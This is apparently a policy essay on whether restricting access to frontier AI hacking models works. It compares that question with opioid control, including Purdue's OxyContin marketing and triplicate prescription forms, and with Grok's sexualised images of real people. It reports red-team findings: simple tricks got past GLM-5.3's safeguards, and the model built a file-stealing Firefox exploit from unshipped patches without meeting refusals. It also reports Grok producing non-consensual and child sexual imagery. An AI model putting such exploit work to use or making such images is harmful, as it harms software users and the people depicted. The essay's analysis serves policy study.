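None of these estimates covers dangerous biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were right. On a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9 per cent, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Answering exam questions is very different from making a virus, but the result gives no reason to assume that open models are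 months behind in biology, where a head start would matter most.

### Anthropic's forecast

In mid-2026 Anthropic forecast that rivals would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. On 29 September its researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but never got past those of the protected Claude models.

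Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But other tests also show GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, where a model must build the most powerful exploit it can from a known flaw, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent. About a month later, Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The two organisations may have run the test differently, so the comparison is rough. Because Z.ai made this improvement by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 rather than training a new model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, a lag measured in July can be out of date by August.

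Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. On Epoch's index, a lag of six to seven months in August put it at the level of January or February, so it had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 is very good at turning a flaw into an exploit and worse at planning a whole break-in.

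Exploits therefore came sooner than Anthropic forecast, and it is too early to judge the forecast for whole attacks. Closed models have also improved. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek.

### What a few months are worth

If open models lag by *L* months, restricting access to a closed model keeps its capability from criminals for at most *L* months. It may be less, because a criminal can steal a login or deceive the company before then. The benefit has a temporary part and a lasting part, and a simple upper limit is

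*B* = *h* × *L* + *v* × *F*

Here *h* is the harm criminals would have done each month with the capability, *F* is the number of flaws defenders fix before an open model can find them, and *v* is the average later harm each fix prevents. The first term stops growing once the open model arrives. The benefit in the second term can last for years, but only if defenders used the time well.

Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A discovered flaw adds to *F* only when someone fixes it. The table shows how many of 10,000 known flaws defenders would fix at three invented speeds.

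| Flaws fixed each month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | All 10,000 |

Doubling the lowest speed helps more than stretching the lag from four months to seven. An American AI company can't do much about how fast Z.ai improves, but it can pay people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic admitted in October that verification and repair were now the hard part, which suggests that Glasswing had too few people doing this work.

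Writing a patch isn't enough to protect users either, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes changes to the code of its Firefox browser before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the AI model GLM-5.3 these unshipped fixes and up to 48 hours to build an attack from them. The model built a web page that read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it and sent the file to the attacker. It did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each, and once in 12 hours.

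That price doesn't include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment, so a beginner couldn't copy them for $1,000. They spent about the same on Google Chrome and failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. But a gang that had paid for the preparation once could reuse it on each new release.

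*F* should therefore count only fixes that users have installed. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an exploit built in two days could still be used before the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the time between test version and release. A hospital that installs updates once a month would also need to install them more often.

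When the lag ends, defenders who never qualified for restricted access get the capability too. Z.ai published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, according to eWeek. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. It also quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who objects that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew does. So open models help defenders most where someone is free to act on what the models find.

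### Theft and copying

Weights can also leak without the developer's consent. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them for anyone to download. This was diversion in the same sense as with drugs, except that a single leak was enough to supply anyone who wanted the weights.

Theft is harder to study when the thief keeps the weights private. The developer may not notice, and if it does, it has little reason to announce the theft. Estimates of the open-weight lag leave out this case because they count only published models. A foreign government with a stolen copy might have the best hacking model while open models were still six months behind. The public can see mostly precautions, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model partly to protect its weights better.

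Distillation, which the resellers' false Claude accounts made possible, doesn't require the weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Graphistry hasn't proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If Graphistry is right, the copying was fast, because GLM-5.2 appeared less than eight weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

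Restricting access protects against copying to some extent, because an ordinary account can't collect exploits that the company gives only to vetted testers. But a rival may not need those exploits, since much of hacking is good programming. eWeek reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3's hacking abilities emerged during later training aimed at coding and at tasks the model carries out on its own. Millions of harmless answers about code could therefore help a rival's model learn to hack, even if the company guarded every exploit its own model wrote. To prevent that, the company would have to restrict the programming help that most of its customers pay for.

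### Costly hardware and hosting firms

One of the better replies comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues, in 4o4-ai's summary, that downloading a model's weights doesn't give anyone the computing power and software needed to use it well. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. Few criminals own such chips, so a gang would normally have to rent them or pay a hosting firm that runs the model and charges by use.

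When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the model, but firms that host the model can still act as controlled channels. They could run the same checks as Anthropic and OpenAI on the requests they receive.

The hosts may not be checking much. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai itself, and met no refusals or safeguards while they built their Firefox attacks. They had presented the work as a security exercise, as a criminal presumably would too, but otherwise behaved like real attackers. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. One attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at advertised prices, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

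Better checks by hosts would push determined users towards renting chips and running the model themselves. The cloud company would see that a customer was paying for a machine, but probably not what the customer asked the model. A rule could still require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents enough chips to run a very large model, though this would help police investigate an attack more than it would prevent one.

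Hosts are useful as a checkpoint only while the model is too big for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year. If open models reach a given level of hacking ability after six or seven months, and home computers can run something as good after twelve, controls on hosts and cloud companies would give defenders about five or six more months to install fixes, nearly doubling the time they have. This estimate is rough because it combines a 2025 figure for general ability with a 2026 figure for hacking.

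### Which models offenders use

A second reply is that most people who misuse AI use whatever is easiest, so a powerful open model changes little if they never bother with it. According to Blanco, Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

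It is some evidence, but a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a tool and for investigators to trace an attack to it. Published cases will also make hosted models look more popular with criminals than they are. When someone misuses a hosted model, the company has a record of the requests and can publish the case. A private copy leaves no such record, and a victim usually can't tell which model wrote a piece of malicious code.

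Security companies have documented less dramatic uses of AI than breaking into a network alone. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites CrowdStrike on attackers who use AI to help write implants (hidden programs that stay on a victim's machine) and the systems that control them. Google has documented attackers who have AI write small scripts as they need them. Neither task clearly requires the most capable model. Saxe also worries that fine-tuned open models could run long romance and investment scams with little supervision, and argues that policy should look beyond denying attackers the best models.

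Access tiers on the newest closed models do nothing to stop people from making intimate images and other abusive content with open tools, which were good enough for this years ago. Harris identified sexual images of children, and of adults who hadn't consented, as perhaps the clearest harm that people with little skill could already do with open models. One of Harris's students installed a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safety features on a laptop in 15 minutes.

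The three Chinese companies behind the false Claude accounts went to a lot of trouble to use a hosted model, but they wanted answers to train on, so they are a poor guide to what a ransom gang would do. On present evidence, restricting the best closed models mainly affects people attempting something that older models can't do. They may be a small share of offenders, but they probably include those who could do the most damage.

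### China's draft export controls

The lag also depends on whether developers keep publishing their best models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This added half a month to *L*. A government could impose a much longer wait, and Beijing has more direct influence over this than Washington because the strongest open models come from China. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing hacking risks doesn't cover open models.

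On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports. One proposed ban would cover exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, critical information systems or core government work.

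The draft controls apply when someone deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when a foreign customer uses it through a website, an app or a programming interface (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring technology and providing access. Shevlane's structured access depends on much the same distinction. The rule does not distinguish between foreign customers, so a ransom gang could use a restricted Chinese model remotely unless the company running it chose to check who its customers were.

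The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so GLM-5.3 would stay available. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. If officials approve nearly all of them, open models' lag behind closed ones will hardly change. If they start refusing licences for models that are good at hacking, open models could fall much further behind, and access controls on closed models would be more useful.

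Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but also describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. Keeping valuable technology at home is at least as plausible a motive, and a ministry with that motive might block a model for its commercial importance and release a dangerous one. Exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, so officials may see what companies plan to send abroad before settling the final list.

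## Whether sellers will undermine the controls

Even where no open model has caught up, delivery controls depend on companies that earn more when more people use their products. The same company often checks customers, monitors how they use the product and reports problems, while its sales staff look for more customers. The makers of fast-acting fentanyl both monitored prescribing and sold the drug, and in five years they reported no doctors for prescribing it to unsuitable patients. OxyContin is a bigger test because it was already in Schedule II, which has the strictest federal rules for any drug with an accepted medical use.

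### How Purdue sold a Schedule II drug

When Purdue launched OxyContin in January 1996, those rules covered prescriptions, registration and the supply of oxycodone, but did not limit how aggressively Purdue could market the drug. In a 2003 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that the law on drug promotion did not distinguish controlled drugs from others.

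Drug companies had to send the FDA their promotional material when they first used it, but they didn't generally need approval beforehand. The FDA received about 34,000 pieces in 2001, and in 2002 it had 39 staff positions to oversee all drug promotion. Purdue gave doctors one promotional video for about three years without submitting it to the FDA.

Purdue took its main sales claim for OxyContin from the FDA-approved label, which stated that the drug's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue admitted in an *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), filed in a federal court in Virginia, that it had no clinical study showing that people were less likely to abuse OxyContin or become addicted to it. The FDA shares the blame, because its officials expected the slow release to deter abusers, and GAO found that they had not recognised how people could defeat it.

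Purdue's sales staff made claims that went well beyond the label. Some told doctors that OxyContin caused no "buzz", that it was less addictive than fast-acting opioids, and that doctors could use it to "weed out" addicts and drug seekers. Purdue trained its sales staff to say that the oxycodone was hard to extract for injection, although its own study had found that an abuser could extract about 68 per cent of the oxycodone in a tablet. Schedule II relies on doctors to be careful, and these claims gave doctors who believed them less reason to be careful.

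Before the launch, the FDA questioned one claim in a draft advertisement, that OxyContin produced fewer "peaks and valleys" in the blood than quick-release oxycodone. Officials suggested showing both drugs on the graph so that readers could judge. Purdue replied that it had deleted the claim. In December 1998, a pharmacist working for Purdue taught much the same claim to all its district sales managers, using a graph that didn't show the company's clinical data. Sales representatives then used similar graphs with doctors, during visits that the FDA didn't observe.

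Purdue handled inconvenient data in a similar way. In 2000 it gave its sales force a journal article suggesting that patients on low doses could stop suddenly without withdrawal symptoms. In February 2001 Purdue received a review that listed 11 patients in the article's study with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to write up the finding or whether it would add to the bad press, and a supervisor advised against writing it up "at this point". Between the date of that review and the end of June, Purdue gave its representatives 10,615 copies of the article.

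Sellers can also turn a safety feature into a sales claim. After Purdue replaced OxyContin in Canada with a tamper-resistant tablet, it called the new product "far safer" in its brochures, according to Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues. It added in small print that nobody had yet established the clinical significance of the results.

The table shows how the campaign grew. The revenue figures come from a 2009 history by Van Zee, cited in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The other figures come from GAO.

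| | 1996 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue's own sales positions | 318 | 671 (2000) |
| Doctors on its call lists | 33,400–44,500 | 70,500–94,000 (2000) |
| Staff bonuses tied to OxyContin | About $1 million | About $40 million (2001) |
| Revenue from OxyContin | $48 million | $1.1 billion (2000) |

In 2001 the average Purdue sales representative earned a salary of $55,000 and a bonus of $71,500. Until that year, a representative could earn a large bonus from the growth in a single doctor's prescriptions. Purdue limited such bonuses after federal prosecutors pointed out that they were possible.

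Purdue sent its representatives mainly to doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids. That is an efficient way to sell any drug, but heavy prescribers include the owners of pill mills. Purdue had used detailed data on individual doctors' prescriptions for marketing since the drug's approval, but it did not start using the data to look for diversion or improper promotion until October 2002. AI companies have a similar choice about their usage records, because a sudden rise in one customer's requests could prompt a call from the sales team or the security team.

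Purdue also gave doctors coupons that patients could exchange for a free first prescription, initially for a 30-day supply and later for a seven-day supply. Patients had redeemed about 34,000 coupons when the programme ended in 2001. Doctors wrote more than seven million OxyContin prescriptions a year, so the sales visits probably mattered much more than the coupons.

OxyContin prescriptions for pain not caused by cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Marketing can't explain the whole rise, because medical organisations were also urging doctors to treat pain more seriously, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that doctors also wrote more prescriptions for other strong opioids outside cancer care. GAO couldn't tell whether places with more OxyContin had more abuse, because the data were too poor.

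### The states with triplicate forms

Alpert, Evans and colleagues, who include researchers from both of the main studies of OxyContin's reformulation, compared states with different prescription rules. When OxyContin went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write Schedule II prescriptions on a three-copy form. The doctor kept one copy, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency.

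Doctors disliked the paperwork and the thought of officials questioning their decisions. As late as 2001, only 57.6 per cent of California's doctors had requested the required forms, so the others could not have prescribed OxyContin.

Purdue knew this before the launch. Its focus groups found that doctors in triplicate states had little interest in the drug, and the report advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". The researchers thought prescriptions in triplicate states would probably be too few to justify separate marketing there.

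By 2000, distributors were supplying over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person in states without the triplicate forms as in states with them. Before 1996, overdose death rates in the two groups followed similar trends and were somewhat higher in the triplicate states, but within a few years the triplicate states had the lower rate. Alpert and colleagues measured how far the gap between the groups had moved from its 1991–1995 level, using much the same kind of model as the reformulation research.

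| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without the forms | Rise above the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

In the first period, states without the forms had 5.46 deaths per 100,000 people, an estimated 1.29 (31 per cent) more than the expected rate of 4.17. The later figures include many deaths from heroin and fentanyl, partly because people switched to those drugs after the 2010 reformulation.

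Five states are a small group, and four of them are very populous, so something else about them might explain the result. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared those four with Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, the largest states without triplicate forms, and the gap grew. They also tried every possible set of five other states, and none had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods. Idaho had few overdose deaths compared with its neighbours, but it fits less well because it had more early OxyContin prescriptions than the other triplicate states.

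Doctors in the triplicate states were not generally more reluctant to prescribe opioids, since the two groups of states received almost the same amount of hydrocodone per person. Hydrocodone combination tablets were in Schedule III, so doctors didn't need the forms to prescribe them.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from marketing rather than the forms themselves. Nobody has published what Purdue spent on marketing in each state at the launch. Between 2013 and 2016, doctors in states without the forms received 44 to 71 per cent more in OxyContin-related payments per head of population, but by then higher prescribing could have attracted the marketing as well as resulted from it.

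Alpert and colleagues also looked at Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped their triplicate forms in 1994. Deaths there rose as fast as in states that had never used the forms. This suggests that the forms left no lasting habit of caution, and Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main cause. But in the five triplicate states, the forms were still discouraging doctors directly during the launch, as well as discouraging Purdue. The comparison with Indiana and Michigan can't separate those two effects.

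All five states had ended their programmes by 2004, but the gap between them and the other states kept growing. This may be because Purdue tended to visit existing heavy prescribers, who were mostly in the other states. Addiction could also explain it, because people there who had started on OxyContin would have kept buying opioids, and dealers would have kept supplying them, even if Purdue had stopped advertising.

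The evidence that the triplicate states escaped much of the later rise in deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that marketing was the reason. Alpert and colleagues estimate that OxyContin's introduction explains 79 per cent of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996. That estimate is less certain still, because it extrapolates to a country without the drug.

Triplicate prescription rules inconvenienced doctors, and they also made OxyContin less profitable to promote. Purdue's 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to "impact the regulatory environment for opioid prescribing in triplicate states", which Alpert and colleagues read as lobbying for repeal.

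### Two guilty pleas

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue, pleaded guilty to a felony for misbranding OxyContin. The company and three executives agreed to pay $634.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). The executives pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia noted in an opinion that prosecutors did not charge them with knowing about the misbranding. ProMarket reports that the administration did not support an earlier recommendation to charge three executives with felonies, and that the Justice Department then sealed the records of its investigation. As a result, doctors who had heard the false claims couldn't read the evidence against those claims.

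Purdue's share of the penalty was $600 million, which prosecutors told the Senate Judiciary Committee was 90 per cent of its profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence. A penalty smaller than the gain is a weak deterrent even if punishment is certain. Some of the profit would have come from honest sales, so the crime itself earned Purdue less than the total, but punishment was also far from certain.

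In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates the first from May 2007, the month of the earlier plea, to at least March 2017. During that time Purdue told the DEA that it had an effective programme against diversion, while it marketed opioids to more than 100 providers it had good reason to believe were diverting them. The DEA's manufacturing quota was supposed to limit diversion, but Purdue sought to increase its quota by giving the agency data that included prescriptions from such doctors as evidence of medical demand.

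Purdue's nominal penalties came to over $8 billion. But the company was already bankrupt, and the government agreed to treat billions of that as junior debt, which might pay less than one cent on the dollar, according to ProgramBusiness' *Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Felonies Over OxyContin Sales* (2020).

### Prescribing software and distributors

Purdue also paid to influence doctors as they decided what to prescribe. Practice Fusion made software for patient records and supported itself with drug advertising rather than software sales, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020) explains. The software could show doctors alerts with advice about the patient they were treating.

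Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, admitted in a 2020 settlement that it had asked an opioid company for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more long-acting opioids. The opioid company's marketing department supplied the money and helped design the alert, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The alert departed from federal guidelines on treating pain. In a plea later that year, Purdue admitted paying Practice Fusion between April and December 2016 to recommend Purdue's opioids.

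Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, but nobody knows how many they would have written anyway. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 similar deals with drug companies, which Practice Fusion did not admit. The settlement required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it.

Practice Fusion left the decision to doctors but changed the advice they saw when they made it. An AI company could weaken its own screening in the same way. If the sales team can adjust the software that scores applicants for risk, the staff who review applications will approve more of them without being told to.

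Distributors had a different duty, to report suspicious orders from pharmacies. In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that McKesson, one of the largest distributors, would pay $150 million for failing to do so. In Colorado, McKesson had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in about five years and reported 16 of them as suspicious. In 2008 it had paid $13.25 million over similar failings and promised to improve.

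McKesson earned money from each delivery and could lose a customer by making a report to the DEA. Cloud companies and resellers that charge by use have the same incentive when they sell access to another company's AI model. They also have less reputation at stake than the developer, whose name is on the model.

### Grok's images of real people

An AI company can encourage misuse through design as well as sales. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on Musk's social network, X. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In late December X made it easier to edit pictures that other people had posted.

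Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes how users soon asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Grok account could post the results publicly on X, so X provided an audience as well as the tool. Someone using a private app would have had to find an audience separately.

A study by the research group AI Forensics, reported by Computer Weekly, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those images showed women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures don't show how many of the adults had consented, but if even a small share of the three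 million images were made without consent, there would be a great many victims.

Cress and McMahon (2026) report in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* that X, in its first public statement, put the responsibility on users who asked for illegal content. Grok's terms of use already banned pornographic images of real people, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) found that the company didn't appear to enforce them regularly, and that users could easily get round its age check because it didn't ask for proof of age.

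On 5 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X then announced that only paying subscribers, whose details it could verify, would be able to create images. Journalists found that non-subscribers could still use the image tool through Grok's website and app.

When X limited the tool to subscribers, it imposed a kind of delivery control. The limit would have made offenders easier to trace and may have deterred some. But payment details don't establish whether the person in an image agreed to it. The limit also gave X a reason to value offenders as customers. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

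Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, warned that companies that "profit from harm and abuse" lose the right to regulate themselves, according to The Star's *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (2026). Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Ireland's online-safety regulator was already discussing Grok with the European Commission, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*.

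Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. His statement didn't address complaints about images of adults, or about sexualised images of children who were not fully naked. By the next day X had said that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, including for paying users. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. California had also opened an inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

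In September Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in October.

X changed its product within about ten days of Ofcom's first contact, while Purdue kept its unsupported claim on OxyContin's label for more than five years. Software is much easier to change than a drug label. X's response was also faster because the images were public, so researchers could count them and regulators could see them. If a chatbot had been helping people with fraud in private conversations, outsiders would have had no such evidence, and the company might have faced little pressure to act.

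X finally addressed the problem by restricting what Grok would do for any user. X could have imposed this restriction at launch.

### "Nudify" apps and the firms that carry them

Makers of "nudify" apps, which are built to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, have no such reason to hold back, because misuse is their product. Any gatekeeping has to come from the firms they depend on, such as app stores, advertising networks, web hosts and payment companies, but those firms also earn money from the apps.

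In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. It put their combined downloads at over 700 million and their revenue at $117 million, some of which went to the stores. Many of the apps had other uses, so the totals overstate the demand for fake nudes. Both stores' rules already banned this kind of sexual content, and both removed some of the apps after the group alerted them.

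Advertising has followed a similar pattern. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the company behind the app CrushAI. The company had repeatedly got its advertisements past Meta's review, and Meta had taken money for them until it caught them.

Cutting off a channel has had some effect. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had received over 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten were offline or unreachable from California. MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. Ofcom has fined one nudify site for lacking proper age checks and reports that some high-risk sites of various kinds are no longer available in Britain.

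Payment firms have also forced changes. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-making models, lost its card processor and banned models that imitate real people. Two months later the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Anyone who knew where to look could still get them, but these closures made it harder to find a tool with a quick search, and a person acting on impulse probably wouldn't know where else to look.

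Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. Such an order could be a stronger threat to a small app maker than a fine, because the maker may be abroad with few assets to seize but still needs a way to take payments.

### Reasons for AI firms to hold back

Purdue and the nudify apps may be poor guides to how a large AI developer will behave. By 2001 OxyContin accounted for 90 per cent of Purdue's prescription sales, so a serious restriction on it threatened the whole company. An AI developer that sells to hospitals, banks and software firms earns little from ransom gangs, and those customers would object if it helped the gangs attack them. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, and its later pause in releasing new frontier models, show that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety.

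Screening costs a company revenue from honest customers as well as from criminals. Suppose that a hacking tool earns $100 million a year, $1 million of it from people who misuse it. A check that stops 90 per cent of the misusers and 5 per cent of the honest customers costs the company $0.9 million in sales to misusers and $4.95 million in sales to honest customers. About 85 per cent of the lost revenue would have come from honest people. Even a company that doesn't want criminals as customers therefore has a reason to loosen the check, and it can sincerely describe the change as better service for legitimate users.

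Business customers can push in the same direction. Some of them value exemptions from data retention, which also make misuse harder to detect.

Liability is a weaker restraint than the size of some settlements suggests. Drug companies have faced more than $50 billion in settlements over deceptive opioid marketing, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. Most of that came two decades or more after OxyContin's launch, when many of the people who had earned bonuses from it would have moved on. A hospital attacked by a ransom gang may find it even harder to sue an AI company, because it usually can't find out which model the gang used. The company's logs might show this, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to keep fewer of them.

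Reputation restrains sellers best when the harm is visible and people can connect it to a product, as they could with Grok. It worked less well on Purdue, which knew about reports of abuse and diversion by March 2000 and kept making false claims for more than a year. A large developer with mostly business customers has stronger reasons for restraint than Purdue did. But a firm that is losing customers to a less careful rival may decide against strict controls unless a rule binds the rival too.

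The triplicate forms would be worth copying in one respect, which is that pharmacies sent the third copy to a state agency without going through Purdue. The DEA, by contrast, relied on Purdue's own account of its programme against diversion. An inspector of AI companies should get approval records directly. The inspector should also see how each company pays the people who make those decisions, since Purdue's bonuses rose from $1 million to $40 million while its representatives were telling doctors that OxyContin was hard to abuse.

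## Who decides on access, and what legitimate users lose

An inspector can read an AI company's approval records to find out whether it lets in the wrong customers. The hospital's security team worries instead that whoever decides on access will turn it away, or approve it too late to be of use. Both kinds of mistake have occurred in American drug control for decades, and legal scholars disagree about who should make its decisions.

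### Why drug control keeps failing

In *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, Lawrence and Pozen (2026) blame the structure of the Controlled Substances Act more than any particular decision about a drug. Lawrence, a former senior adviser at the DEA, and Pozen think the Act ignores three features of mind-altering drugs.

Lawrence and Pozen use the term *prohibition problem* to mean that a ban backfires when people still want the drug. Tougher enforcement also pushes smugglers towards stronger drugs, which take up less space. Lawrence and Pozen cite the move from opioid pills to heroin and then to fentanyl. Opioids killed more than 20,000 Americans a year in the late 2000s and nearly 80,000 in 2023.

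Bans can work if they come early. The DEA shut down the trade in methaqualone (Quaalude), a sedative, soon after it became a club drug in the 1970s. The market was still new, and safer sedatives such as Valium were fairly easy to get. This is a reason to restrict a dangerous AI capability before many people rely on it, and to leave users a safer tool, such as a scanner that reports flaws without writing exploits.

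The *pharma problem* is that sellers exploit whatever legal market remains. A firm with a habit-forming product gains a lot from each new user, and a patent keeps competitors from sharing the demand it creates. The Act relies on doctors to resist the sales pressure. Purdue is the best-known case, but Lawrence and Pozen also describe telehealth companies that allegedly promoted Adderall, a stimulant, for nonmedical use during the pandemic. The surge in use contributed to later shortages. Only a few companies sell the strongest AI models, so each has much to gain from lobbying over the rules, even though the models aren't addictive in the way these drugs are.

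The *pluralism problem* is that experts can't settle disputes about values. Pharmacologists can estimate how often a drug kills people for a given dose, purity and setting, but their expertise doesn't tell them how much weight to give to a religious experience or an enjoyable evening. The Act counts only medical benefits, in effect valuing all others at zero. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, has for years included recreation and aesthetics in its benefit estimates.

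This also affects who gets to testify. When the DEA planned a hearing on marijuana's schedule, a veterans' group and a Cherokee marijuana entrepreneur, who both wanted to speak about nonmedical benefits, went to court because the agency had excluded them. The judge running the proceedings refused to hear testimonials from patients.

AI companies face a similar question of values when they decide how many honest researchers to turn away to stop one ransom gang. Testers can measure how often a model completes an attack, but companies can't answer the question from that figure.

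Fixing one of these problems tends to make another worse. Legalising a drug ends the harm from the ban but gives sellers a bigger market. Giving the decision to independent experts limits sellers' influence but leaves the experts to make value judgements on which they have no special authority.

### Managed market access and a reply

Lawrence and Pozen would keep the schedules, because voters and legislators can follow a short list of options more easily than detailed rules that only industry insiders understand. The same argument favours a few common access tiers for AI over a different scheme at each company.

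They would take scheduling decisions away from the DEA, which they say has never granted a petition to reclassify a drug unless a pharmaceutical company filed it. They would prefer the health secretary to decide, because the secretary answers directly to the president. The secretary would have to consider nonmedical benefits and the costs of enforcement, perhaps with advice from randomly chosen citizens.

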